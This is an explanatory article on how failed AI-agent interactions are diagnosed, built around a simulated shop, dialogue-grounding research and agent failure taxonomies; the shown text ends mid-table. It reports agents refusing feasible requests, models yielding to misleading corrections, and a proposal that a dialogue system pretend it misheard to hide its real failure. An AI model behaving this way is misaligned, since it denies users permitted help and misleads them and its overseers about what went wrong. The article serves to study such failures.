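# How to tell whether a human-AI interaction failed through misunderstanding or through a breakdown in the process

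## What can go wrong between a request and its result?

Failure diagnosis means finding out why a person's request to an AI system led to the wrong result. The main distinction is between misunderstanding and process breakdown. In a misunderstanding, the model acted on something other than what the person wanted, because it misread a clear request or because the request was ambiguous. In a process breakdown, the model interpreted the request correctly, but a faulty tool, another part of the software or a rule stopped the work. Some failures fit neither category because the model interpreted the request correctly and nothing stopped the work, but it did the task badly.

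The person who asked often cannot tell these failures apart, because in each case the result doesn't arrive. The people who run the system need to know which one occurred, because the repairs differ. Developers also use complaints and scores in training, so a wrong diagnosis can teach the model the wrong behavior.

### Agents, traces and training

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, passes that text on, runs the tools and returns their results. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together, so an "agent error" may come from either.

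A tool call is a structured message in which the model names a function and fills in its arguments, such as a cancellation function and an order number. The harness executes the call, and the model sees the result or an error message at the next step. The trace is the full record, in order, of a run's messages, tool calls, tool results and errors. It differs from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

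Code, a human or a judge model can grade the run. A judge model is a language model that grades or diagnoses another model's output. It can handle open-ended work that a fixed program cannot check, but its verdicts vary between runs, and developers have to calibrate them against human experts.

In training from human preferences, people compare responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people will prefer, and training shifts the main model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Where a program can check the work, reinforcement learning can also work without human comparisons. The model attempts a task, the program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods commonly give one judgement for a whole response or run. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) note in *CausalFlow* that this does not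 show which step caused a failure. Deciding which parts of a run to reinforce or discourage is called the credit assignment problem.

### The path of a request

The path from a request to its result is easy to follow in a simulated shop. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having one language model play a shopper and another act as the store's agent. The store has 50 types of product, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and a written policy.

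The path starts with the shopper's goal, which the simulated shopper receives as an instruction hidden from the agent. The shopper then puts the goal into words, and may leave out details or make the request ambiguous. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) lists corrections to several τ-bench scripts. One of these scripts never gave the shopper a reason for cancelling, although the expected result contained a specific one.

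Next, the model interprets the request using the conversation so far, the policy and any records it looks up. This is the stage where it can misread the user's intent. Researchers who study human dialogue divide this stage further, into four levels of communication. The model then makes a plan based on its interpretation and carries it out through tool calls. Even a sound plan can fail here if an endpoint is down or a tool returns a wrong result.

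In τ-bench, some policy checks are coded into the tools. The exchange function, for example, returns an error if the order has not yet arrived. Other checks exist only as written rules that the agent has to apply, such as the rule that it must list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before making it. A block can therefore appear as a tool error or as a refusal in the chat. Other systems add a separate filter around the model.

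The reply and the verdict come last. In τ-bench the verdict is a reward of 0 or 1, and a run earns 1 only if the final database exactly matches a target state and the agent's messages contain any information the shopper needed. Verdicts can be wrong too. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed runs by hand and traced 4 of them to typos or ambiguities in the shopper's instruction, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) mentions later audits that found further faults in the benchmark's tasks and rewards. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench until a researcher found ambiguous tasks and a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. A broken grader counts as a pipeline fault, even though it runs after the agent has finished its work.

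### The blue bottle

Suppose a shopper tells a store's agent, "cancel my order and get me the blue one", and complains a week later that the blue one never came. The order is still pending and contains one black water bottle, which also comes in blue. As in τ-bench, the agent can change an item in a pending order to another option of the same product, once, after the shopper agrees. It can't place a new order or modify a cancelled one, so the only good way to serve this shopper is to swap black for blue in the existing order, even though the shopper said "cancel".

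In the first case, the agent misreads the shopper's intent. It looks up the order, sees the black bottle, and finds that the blue one is in stock. Its trace shows a plan to cancel now and leave the shopper to buy a blue bottle later. It asks "Shall I cancel the order?", gets a yes, and the cancellation tool works. Everything needed to work out what the shopper meant was available. *FAMA* (2026), which catalogues failures of tool-using agents, describes a similar failure, in which an agent processes a return when the user implicitly wants an exchange. The remedy is to improve the agent's interpretation rather than its tools, through better instructions, training examples of this kind of phrasing, or a confirmation that spells out what will happen to the blue bottle.

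In the ambiguous example, the shopper has two pending orders, a black bottle and a black backpack, both available in blue. Neither the message nor the history shows which one the shopper means. The agent picks the backpack, asks "Shall I switch it to blue?", gets a yes and makes the swap. The remedy is for the agent to ask "The bottle or the backpack?" and for training to reward asking that question.

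In the tool fault case, the shopper again has one order. The agent proposes the swap, gets consent and calls the right tool with the right arguments. The tool returns a success message but doesn't save the change to the database, so the agent wrongly tells the shopper that the blue bottle is coming. Engineers need to fix the tool, and penalising the model for this run would penalise correct behaviour.

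In the policy refusal, the agent declines because the warehouse has already processed the order, and the store allows changes only to pending or delivered orders. The agent should explain the rule and tell the shopper that they can exchange the black bottle once it arrives. If many shoppers run into the rule, the store may want to change it. But a refusal in the trace does not prove that a rule forbade the task. If the order had still been pending, the same refusal would have been the model's mistake. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) records agents that rejected feasible requests because the wording did not quite match the policy, and agents that gave up a subtask because they wrongly believed they lacked the tool.

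The remaining case is execution error. The agent understands the request, plans the swap and gets consent, but enters the item number of the green bottle by mistake. Yao and colleagues found many failures like this, in which the agent made the right type of call with a wrong argument. Checking the item number against the catalogue would catch the error, and a more capable model would probably make it less often.

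The shopper gives all five runs the same thumbs-down. A τ-bench-style grader would give 0 to the cancelled order, the lost update and the green bottle, but it would give the refusal a 1 if whoever wrote the task knew the rule and set the unchanged order as the target.

Some experimental evidence supports matching remedies to causes. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled failed runs by kind before looking at the effect of any fix, then compared how the same tasks fared under different fixes. For failures of knowledge or reasoning, a stronger model had an advantage of 64.5 percentage points over the average of the other fixes. For failures in carrying out steps, a richer harness, such as one that feeds error messages back and allows retries, had an advantage of 9.6 points. But the match is loose, because a stronger model rescued the most runs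 of every kind, and no single fix worked in 59.7% of comparisons. None of the labels covers a misread or ambiguous request, so the findings apply to only part of the path from request to result.

### What counts as a cause

The remedies above rely on an informal test, which identifies the cause of a failed run by finding the smallest change that would have made it succeed. In the blue bottle example, that change is a different reading of "cancel", one extra question, a working tool, a relaxed rule or a corrected item number, depending on the failure.

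*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this test in a checklist of yes/no questions for nine kinds of failure. For a blocked task, the annotator must decide whether the plan would be "feasible and correct if this block were removed". Four of the labels roughly match the causes here: "intent–plan misalignment" matches misread intent, "under-specified user intent" an ambiguous request, "system failure" a tool fault, and "guardrails triggered" a policy refusal. Most of the others are execution errors, but one covers requests that no available tool can perform.

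The test also separates the error that caused a failure from other errors along the way. Barke and colleagues look for the critical step, the first error from which the agent does not recover. In one run of Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents, the web-browsing agent failed to get a PDF. The coordinating agent passed the job to a file-handling agent, which then tried to read a file at a path that did not exist. An earlier dataset listed the browsing failure as the cause. Barke and colleagues chose the invented path instead, because the agents had already worked around the first problem. Of the Magentic-One traces they annotated, 68% contain at least two failures.

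The size of the change matters because a large enough one could make any failed run succeed (a human could take over the whole task, for example). Bonagiri and colleagues replace one step at a time, work out how the rest of the run would then go, and keep the smallest edit that turns failure into success. They take this approach from Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation. They found such an edit for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. Only 201 of those edits come from the benchmark where they could execute the altered run. For the other 354, they relied on a prediction of the outcome, which is weaker evidence.

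Reading the trace is even weaker evidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that labeling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. Re-running the agent also needs a control, since it may succeed on a second try by luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a simulated retailer's back office to an earlier moment and let the same agent continue. When they repeated the agent's original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded anyway. They subtract a baseline of this kind from every score.

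A failed run can have two causes at once. In the case of the bottle and the backpack, the shopper could have named the bottle or the agent could have asked, and either would have prevented the failure. In a real example from τ-bench, a shopper wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from one order, but the store allows only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged one item, so the other could no longer be exchanged. Yao and colleagues class this as the agent's failure to follow the rule, but also observe that the shopper approved the single exchange without knowing the rule existed.

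Sometimes neither repair is enough alone. Suppose the agent enters the green bottle's number and the tool also loses the update. Correcting only the number would leave the database unchanged, while fixing only the tool would get the shopper a green bottle, so the smallest successful change includes both repairs. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the errors in a run as a graph and rates each one by whether fixing it alone would prevent or substantially reduce the failure. That rating suits the bottle and the backpack, but here both faults would presumably rate low, even though the shopper needs both fixed.

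### Who needs the diagnosis

The model needs to identify the type of failure soonest, because it has to choose between asking, retrying and declining during the run. It has access to the conversation, the policy and the tool results, but not to the shopper's goal, and it can check the database only through its tools. The false success message in the blue-bottle story therefore looks the same to it as a real one. Jin and colleagues found that, in a search task with a small model, error feedback and retries rescued 24.2% of the failures that had left an error signal and 1.5% of those that had not.

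The user knows the goal but usually sees only the chat. In τ-bench, for example, the shopper cannot see the tool calls. A reply such as "I meant the bottle" provides evidence that isn't in any log, but Anthropic warns that users rarely explain why something failed.

Developers can open the trace. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of product documentation, recommends grading traces because they give more data on why an agent failed than a black-box evaluation does. But even with a full trace, developers have to infer the shopper's goal from the shopper's words. They would also miss the lost update unless someone compared the trace with the database.

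An overseer, whether a person or another model, may have to judge a run before it ends. Canale and Soulis showed supervisor models each irreversible action before it took effect and let them replace one per run, without telling them whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate on failing runs by 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards, but by 30.6 points when it had to intervene during the run. The three other models they compared this way showed no detectable gap between the two conditions. In the misread order, the overseer can intervene just before the cancellation call, when the trace already contains the black bottle, the blue one in stock and a plan that will deliver neither.

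## How did dialogue research separate mishearing, misunderstanding and refusal?

Long before language models, engineers were diagnosing failed requests in telephone booking systems and voice assistants. They took their main framework from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied how people in conversation make sure they understand each other. Clark split communication into levels, and engineers found that failures at different levels call for different responses.

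### Presenting and accepting

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara isn't sure of the last few words and asks "have a car?" She answers no only after Alan says yes. In Clark and Brennan's view, Alan has asked his question only once Barbara has shown that she understood it.

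Every contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence that they understood it. This phase can take several turns. Barbara's question and Alan's yes both belong to it, and it ends when she begins her answer.

Grounding is the work that both people do to get through these phases. Since understanding is never perfect, they aim to reach the point where both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion. According to Skantze's *Miscommunication and error handling*, how much evidence this takes depends on the listener's uncertainty, how serious a mistake would be and the effort of checking. A travel agent repeats "to Paris" to a customer because a ticket to the wrong city would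 be a serious mistake, but the customer has no need to repeat the agent's name.

A paraphrase is stronger evidence of understanding than a nod or an "uh huh", because it shows what listeners have understood and not only that they think they have. In the blue bottle example, the shopper's yes to "Shall I cancel the order?" is weak evidence, because the shopper may think the cancellation is the first step of a swap. If the agent had asked "Shall I cancel the black bottle and leave you to order the blue one?", the shopper would probably have objected.

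Skantze credits David Traum with identifying a problem with requiring positive evidence. If every utterance needs an acceptance, and an acceptance is itself an utterance, the process never ends. Clark and Brennan answer that some evidence, such as continued attention or a relevant next turn, needs no separate acceptance. Skantze still finds it unclear when positive evidence stops being necessary, and suggests that people sometimes accept the lack of any sign of a problem instead. For example, someone who sends an email usually assumes it arrived unless they get an error message.

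### The four levels

Clark (1996), in *Grounding*, a chapter of *Using Language*, describes communication as a ladder of four levels, which engineers who adopted it call channel, signal, intention and conversation. At the channel level, the speaker makes a sound or gesture and the listener attends to it. At the signal level, the listener identifies the words. At the intention level, the listener works out what the speaker means by them, and at the conversation level, the listener considers the speaker's proposal and takes it up. If someone says "This room is cold" to get a window closed, a listener can hear every word and still miss the request, or recognise the request and leave the window open.

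A level can succeed only if the levels below it do, because the speaker performs each action by means of the one below. Clark calls this upward completion. People make sounds to present words, present words to convey a meaning, and convey a meaning to propose something. A listener who isn't paying attention can't identify the words, so can't understand or take up the proposal either.

Success at a higher level of communication is evidence of success at the levels below it. If Barbara gives a fitting answer to Alan's question, he can infer that she understood it, heard it and was paying attention. This downward evidence saves people from checking each level separately, but it can mislead. *Toward a Taxonomy of Communication Errors* (Paek, 2003) describes non-native speakers who happen to give the expected response without having understood what the other person said. Their conversation partners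 then wrongly assume that they understood.

The levels can also apply to parts of an utterance. Barbara understood the first part of Alan's question but was unsure about the end, so she asked only about the end.

### Non-understanding, misunderstanding and refusal

Dialogue researchers also distinguish non-understanding from misunderstanding. In a non-understanding, the listener reaches no interpretation or isn't confident enough to choose one. In a misunderstanding, the listener settles on an interpretation the speaker did not intend. Either can happen at several levels. At the signal level, for example, mishearing "Thursday" as "Friday" is a misunderstanding, and hearing only noise is a non-understanding.

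A listener notices a non-understanding at once and can ask the speaker to repeat. A misunderstanding feels like understanding to the listener, so it is usually the speaker who discovers it, from an odd reply, if anyone does. The delay can make recovery harder. In *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs* (2002), Shin and Narayanan studied recorded calls in which some users discovered an error only because the system included its wrong interpretation in its next question. These users were less likely to get back on track, and took longer to do so, than users whose system had openly rejected the utterance or asked again.

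Refusal is different because it can follow perfect understanding. *Informationalized conversation*, a blog post, quotes Clark's example of an interviewer who asks a prospective student which modern poets she has been reading. The student could understand the question and still refuse to answer. Clark nevertheless makes the listener's response the top level of the ladder. Skantze doubts that a failure there should count as miscommunication. If one person suggests a film and the other says no because they have already seen it, they have successfully communicated that the film is not an option.

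If the shop's agent declines the swap and explains that the warehouse has already processed the order, it has communicated successfully in Skantze's sense. Clarifying the shopper's request further would not help. But if the agent says only "I can't do that", the shopper may reasonably wonder whether it misunderstood.

### Five patterns out of sixteen

Paek turned the levels into a classification scheme for errors. Each error is a row of four bits, for channel, signal, intention and conversation, from lowest to highest. A 0 means the two parties have grounded that level, and a 1 means uncertainty remains. Four bits allow sixteen combinations, but Paek argues that only five can occur between people, because once a level fails, every level above it must fail too. Four of the rows correspond to the four levels where failure can start, and the fifth has no failure.

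Applied to the shop, the five rows look like this:

| Row | Lowest failing level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | None | The agent and the shopper agree to swap black for blue |
| 0001 | Conversation | The shopper asks for a change that the store doesn't allow, and doesn't yet know about the rule |
| 0011 | Intention | The agent takes "cancel" to mean cancel and nothing more |
| 0111 | Signal | The shopper phones, and noise on the line covers "the blue one" |
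| 1111 | Channel | The shopper's message never reaches the agent |

A row such as 1000 would mean that a listener paid no attention to an utterance, yet both parties were sure the listener had understood it.

The speaker and the listener can hold different beliefs about the same utterance. In a typical misunderstanding, the listener believes there were no errors (0000), while the speaker sees errors (0011). Paek records any error that either of them sees, since grounding requires both to be satisfied. The scheme leaves out errors that neither party brings up. For example, the shopper and the agent both believe 0000 for the week before the shopper complains about the cancelled order.

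The scheme also gives the same code to some causes that an AI agent's developers would need to tell apart. Paek puts underspecified utterances in the same row as misunderstandings, so an agent that picks the backpack because the request was ambiguous gets 0011, just like one that misreads a clear request. The lost database update and the green bottle both get 0000, because the agent and the shopper understood each other and the failure came afterwards. The four bits can show that communication succeeded, but we need other evidence to find out why the blue bottle did not arrive. In research on robots, a 2018 classification by Honig and Oron-Gilad, summarised in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), explicitly separates technical failures from interaction failures.

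Paek warns that machines can break the five-row pattern. Most spoken dialogue systems of the time joined separate black-box components. A speech recogniser might have very low confidence in a word but pass on its best guess as plain text, which the next component would interpret with full confidence. The result is 0100, where the system registers uncertainty about the words but not about their meaning. People aren't used to repairing such errors because they don't meet them in conversation. Paek therefore advises designers to share uncertainty between components, so that low confidence at one level also lowers confidence at the levels above.

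### Choosing a response by expected utility

Paek had already helped build such a system, Quartet, which estimates how likely a failure is at each level and chooses its response accordingly. Paek and Horvitz (2000) present it in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*. They used it in two prototypes: a receptionist for Microsoft's front desks and Presenter, which changed PowerPoint slides on spoken command.

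Quartet uses Bayesian networks, which infer the probability of something hidden from what a system can observe. One module estimates whether the user is addressing the system and whether the system has identified the user's words, using evidence such as the direction of the user's face and the speech recogniser's confidence. A second module estimates the user's goal. A control layer combines these estimates with the conversation history and assigns a probability to failure at each of the four levels and to a fifth state, "okay".

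The system then compares its possible responses. The expected utility of a response *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *E*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where *s* runs over the possible states, *E* is the evidence, and U(*a*, *s*) is the value of giving response *a* when the true state is *s*. (The full system also considers whether the user is engaged in a joint activity with it or with someone else.)

An invented example shows how this works. A shopper phones the store, and the system has three options. The values of each option, on an arbitrary scale, are:

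| Response | It understood | It misheard the words | It heard correctly but misread the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on its best guess | 10 | −12 | −12 |
| Ask the shopper to repeat | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ask "You want to swap black for blue?" | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the three states have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on a noisy line. Acting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −5.4, asking for a repeat is worth 4.3 and asking for confirmation is worth 3.6, so the system asks the shopper to repeat. On a clear line, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Asking for a repeat is then worth only 2.3, because hearing the same words again would not resolve the doubt about their meaning, and asking for confirmation is best at 5.2. If the system is 90% sure that it understood and the other two states are equally likely, acting is best at 7.8. The system can therefore choose a sensible response without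 being certain of the diagnosis.

In one dialogue that Paek and Horvitz report, a visitor told the prototype receptionist about a friend on the third floor and asked whether to call him. The speech recogniser garbled the sentence, and the system's best guess, that the visitor wanted directions, had a probability of about one half. Quartet rated a failure at the signal level as most likely, so it said that it might not have heard properly and asked for a repeat. In another dialogue, a user kept correcting the Presenter prototype for doing the wrong thing, even though the recogniser reported high confidence. Quartet then rated a failure to understand the user's intention as more likely than a failure to recognise the words, and asked the user to confirm. When that kept failing too, it raised the probability that the conversation as a whole had broken down, and after the third turn its best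 option was to step outside the dialogue and troubleshoot.

The channel level allowed Presenter to ignore correctly recognised speech when the speaker had turned away to address the audience.

In a survey for *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (1999), Paek and Horvitz asked 104 people to imagine a receptionist who had not understood them. The respondents preferred "can you repeat that?" to a request for more information. Paek and Horvitz suggest that repairs burden people more at higher levels, and they consider having the system pretend that it misheard when it had actually failed to work out the user's intention. This would hide the real cause from the user, and the transcript would show a hearing problem that had not occurred.

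These papers show how a system can reason about levels, but they don't measure how often it identifies the right one. Paek and Horvitz set up the first networks by hand and illustrate them with individual dialogues.

### RoomLine

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (2005), Bohus and Rudnicky measured where errors come from in real use. Their system, RoomLine, took telephone reservations for 13 conference rooms. Forty-six people tried to complete up to ten scenarios each, which gave 449 sessions and 8,278 user turns. RoomLine failed to understand 17.0% of the turns and misunderstood 13.5%.

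Bohus and Rudnicky traced these errors to four sources, one for each level:

- At the channel level, the component that detects where speech begins and ends cut an utterance short or sent an empty one.
- At the signal level, the speech recogniser got the words wrong, for example by turning "Thursday morning" into "Friday morning".
- At the intention level, the user phrased a valid request in a way that the system's grammar did not include. RoomLine could handle "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation", but not "erase reservation".
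- At the conversation level, the user asked for something that the system could not do, such as finding out whether a room had windows.

Speech recognition errors caused 62% of the non-understandings and 77% of the misunderstandings. About 30% of the non-understandings came from requests outside RoomLine's grammar or abilities, and a better recogniser would not have fixed those. Some were attempts to correct a misunderstanding, such as "You got the wrong day!" RoomLine could not handle these corrections, so it logged them as new failures.

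RoomLine caused some non-understandings itself by rejecting any interpretation whose confidence score was too low, a rule meant to prevent misunderstandings. In the sessions that Bohus and Rudnicky used for this analysis, the rule raised the share of non-understood turns from 10.1% to 17.2%, and about 40% of the rejected turns had been interpreted correctly. RoomLine could therefore respond with a message such as "Sorry, I didn't catch that" even when it had interpreted the user correctly.

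Bohus and Rudnicky fitted a statistical model that predicts a session's success from its rates of misunderstanding and non-understanding. In the model, a misunderstanding counts 2.24 times as heavily against success as a non-understanding. The model predicts that a session will succeed about 57% of the time if the system misunderstands 30% of the turns and makes no other errors, and about 96% of the time if it fails to understand 30% and misunderstands none.

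The study also tested whether knowing the source of a failure helps a system to recover. RoomLine had ten ways to respond to a non-understanding, including asking for a repeat, asking for a rephrasing, giving help and moving on to another question. It chose among them at random for one group of users, while for the other group a person, Bohus, listened to the call and had a second or two to choose. Asking for a repeat made sense if a slamming door had drowned out the user, but not if the user had said "erase reservation", because the repeat would only produce the same unknown phrase.

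The human's choices helped non-native speakers of English, who were struggling most. Their task success rose from 31.6% to 57.4%, while native speakers succeeded 85.2% of the time in both groups. Asking for a repeat improved the most as a strategy. It led to a correctly understood next turn in 33.7% of cases when the system used it at random and in 53.0% when the human chose it. None of the other nine strategies showed a detectable improvement, although the human used some too rarely for a clear comparison.

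This is evidence that matching the response to the cause matters, but the human could hear the caller, whereas RoomLine could not rely on its speech recognition. Bohus and Rudnicky say the result proves only that a better policy exists. Bohus later reported in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007) that a deployed system had learned a more effective policy from its own calls.

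The results also include a case where diagnosis was unnecessary. When strategies were chosen at random, moving on to another question was the most successful, at 64.4%. A user whose answer to "small or large?" isn't understood can often answer a question about a particular room instead, whatever caused the first failure.

### Failure Point Isolation at Amazon

By the 2020s, voice assistants handled too many requests for people to check by hand. In *FPI* (Failure Point Isolation), Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to find the faulty component in a commercial assistant. Most of the team worked on Amazon's Alexa. To process a request, the assistant first detected its wake word, then turned the speech into text, classified the request by topic and intent, identified any names in it, such as a song title, and produced a result.

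Annotators labelled about 11.5 million requests in eight languages as correct or as an error at one of these five stages. When several stages failed, they named the first, because an early error tends to cause the later ones. An early error did not count if a later stage recovered from it. In one of the paper's examples, the recogniser turns "garage door" into "garbage door" and the assistant can't find such a door, so speech recognition is at fault. In another, the recogniser drops the word "the" and the door opens anyway. When a user says "Make me a sandwich" and the assistant replies that it doesn't know how, it has worked as designed, even though the request goes unmet. This agrees with Skantze's view of refusals.

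Khaziev and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. They tested the model on about 58,000 sessions with more carefully checked labels:

| Label | Model's F1 | Single annotator's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| False wake | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Speech recognition | 55.1 | 61.5 |
| Topic or intent | 42.5 | 44.0 |
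| Names | 30.4 | 33.8 |
| Result | 57.8 | 56.1 |
| Correct | 94.1 | 91.6 |
| Average | 53.5 | 57.4 |

Khaziev and colleagues summarise this as 92.2% of human performance, which describes the comparison fairly, but the human standard is low. The average also includes requests that the assistant handled correctly, which are easy to label. For the five kinds of error alone, the averages are 45.3 for the model and 50.6 for the annotator. Errors of topic or intent, which are the closest to a misread request, were harder for both than errors in the final result. Part of the difficulty is that the failure point can be ambiguous unless someone corrects each component and runs the request again, as Khaziev and colleagues acknowledge. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the same problem about agent transcripts.

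The model's score depended heavily on the kind of evidence it was given. An early version averaged 21.4 with only the text of the current request. Adding the assistant's reply raised this to 33.1, and adding the turns before and after raised it to 40.3, partly because users who rephrase a request reveal that something went wrong. Adding logs from the components, such as their confidence scores, raised it to 51.4. Changes to the model and its training added the final two points.

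The method records only one failure per request, so it would miss one of the two faults if an agent entered the wrong item number and the tool also lost the update. The method also shows which component failed but doesn't show what went wrong inside it.

### Without separate modules

A language model has no separate recogniser or parser. The same network reads the words, works out what the user wants and writes the reply, without producing an intermediate transcript or intent label for an engineer to check. It has no direct equivalent of the component logs that added 11 points to the Amazon model's score. If the agent in the shop cancels the order, an engineer can't tell from a log whether the agent lost track of the words "get me the blue one" or misunderstood them.

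Downward evidence is also weaker with a language model. A person who gives a fitting reply has usually understood, but a model can produce a fluent and relevant reply to almost anything. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) observes that current models appear to guess what users want and carry on, where a person might first resolve the uncertainty. A non-understanding, which the listener would have noticed at once, then becomes a misunderstanding, which was the more damaging error in RoomLine. A model's acceptance of a correction is weak evidence too, since *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that some models give way easily even to misleading corrections.

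The levels still apply, because Clark defined them by what speakers and listeners do, not by software components. Researchers can test them without access to a model's internals by changing the input at one level. *Pardon?* (2026) does this with models that take speech directly, by masking part of a recorded utterance. If the missing part is essential to the question, a reliable model should notice and ask for it. If it makes no difference, the model should answer, and a request for clarification counts as a failure. Comparing the two cases shows whether a model can detect a problem at the signal level.

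Another approach defines the stages by the utterances in a transcript. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examines language models that solve puzzles together and distinguishes four kinds of failure: a model states something well-formed but invented, nobody asks a necessary question, the dialogue ends before the models have combined what they know, or the model that made a proposal confirms it without waiting for its partner to check. An analyst can look for each failure in the text alone, although these stages are not Clark's levels. According to the paper, the same division should work for less structured tasks, such as two models editing code together.

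The older methods apply more directly to the software around a language model, which still consists of separate components. The harness, the tools and any filters have their own logs, so an engineer can look for the first stage that failed, as the Amazon annotators did. Paek's warning about modular systems also applies here, since the false success message in the blue bottle example gave the agent no sign that it might be wrong.

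## How often does each cause occur in failed agent runs?

Amazon's annotators could sort errors by component because the voice assistant had five known stages. Researchers who study agents usually have no such list, so they read traces, note what went wrong, and turn their notes into a taxonomy, a set of defined failure types. Counting the failures of each type gives a rough idea of how common each cause is, but the counts vary a great deal. The share of agents that lacked information the task needed was a third in one set of failed runs and zero in another.

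### How researchers build a taxonomy

Barke and colleagues built theirs in two stages. Three annotators first read traces step by step. Whenever an agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, they recorded the step, the reason and a short description of the failure, known as an open code. They also marked each run's critical step. The annotators reused existing codes where they could and merged related ones into broader categories. In the shop, for example, "cancelled when the shopper wanted a swap" and "processed a return when the shopper wanted an exchange" might both fall under "misread the goal".

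When new traces stopped producing new kinds of failure, the annotators froze the list of definitions. They then chose labels only from that list and relabelled the earlier traces with it. They also tried the list on 45 runs from other datasets, which they had not used to develop it. Labelling took 20 to 24 minutes per trace on average, and 62.5 hours in total.

Researchers then test whether different people apply the labels in the same way. Simple percentage agreement can mislead here, because two people who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

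κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 failed runs as either "misread intent" or "other". They agree on "misread intent" for 10 runs and on "other" for 80, and disagree about the remaining 10. Each used "misread intent" 15 times. The observed agreement is 0.90, but chance alone would produce 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is therefore 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61, much lower than the observed agreement.

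Barke and colleagues had three people label the same 30 runs, and the three pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. This agreement is high, but it doesn't prove that the labels are correct. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a judge model labelled more than 3,600 failure traces. People checked random samples of its labels, but the kappa of 0.928 measures only how consistent the judge's labels were across repeated runs, so a judge that made the same mistakes every time would score 1.

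### MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which later taxonomies often use as a reference point. MAST covers teams of models, such as ChatDev, a simulated software company in which one model writes code and another reviews it. Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, but this figure comes from few traces and from annotators who had already discussed their disagreements. On two systems not used to develop the taxonomy, the kappa was 0.79.

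A judge model, OpenAI's o1, applied the labels to all 1,642 traces from seven systems. It agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.77. An earlier version without worked examples in its prompt was right on 89% of labels but had a kappa of only 0.58, probably because most failure types are absent from most traces.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- System design issues make up 44.2% of the total. The largest are repeating steps that are already complete (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%) and disobeying the task specification (11.8%).
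- Misalignment between agents makes up 32.4%. Its largest mode is acting in a way that contradicts the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), and it also includes failing to ask for clarification (6.8%).
- Problems with verification, such as checking the result badly or stopping too early, make up 23.5%.

One trace can have several labels, but these percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all labels, not of all runs. *UniACE* (2026) reports its failure statistics in the same way and warns that they don't show the proportion of failed runs. The MAST dataset also seems to include successful runs, since it has 30 traces per system from a set of 30 programming problems, and the systems solved some of those problems.

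MAST has no label for misread intent. A misreading could lead an agent to disobey the task specification, but so could several other problems. Cemri and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and ChatDev wrote a program that used a fixed word list. The request didn't rule out a fixed list, so its wording could have caused the failure. But when they explicitly asked for a game without one, ChatDev still used a fixed list. Clearer descriptions of each agent's role raised ChatDev's overall success rate by 9.4%, with the same model and user prompts.

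The taxonomy also has no labels for broken tools or blocked actions. This doesn't mean such failures are rare, because Cemri and colleagues deliberately focused on failures that better system design could reduce.

### The nine categories of AgentRx

AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' benchmark, is more useful for separating misunderstanding from process breakdown. It gives each failed run one label, for its critical step. The current version has 170 runs in four sets; Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes an earlier release with 115. The retail set comes from τ-bench, the simulated shop; the cloud set from Flash, which follows troubleshooting guides when a cloud service has a problem; and the web set from Magentic-One. The mixed set takes five runs from each of nine kinds of task in other datasets.

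| Category | Retail (39 runs) | Magentic-One (44) | Cloud (42) | Mixed (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
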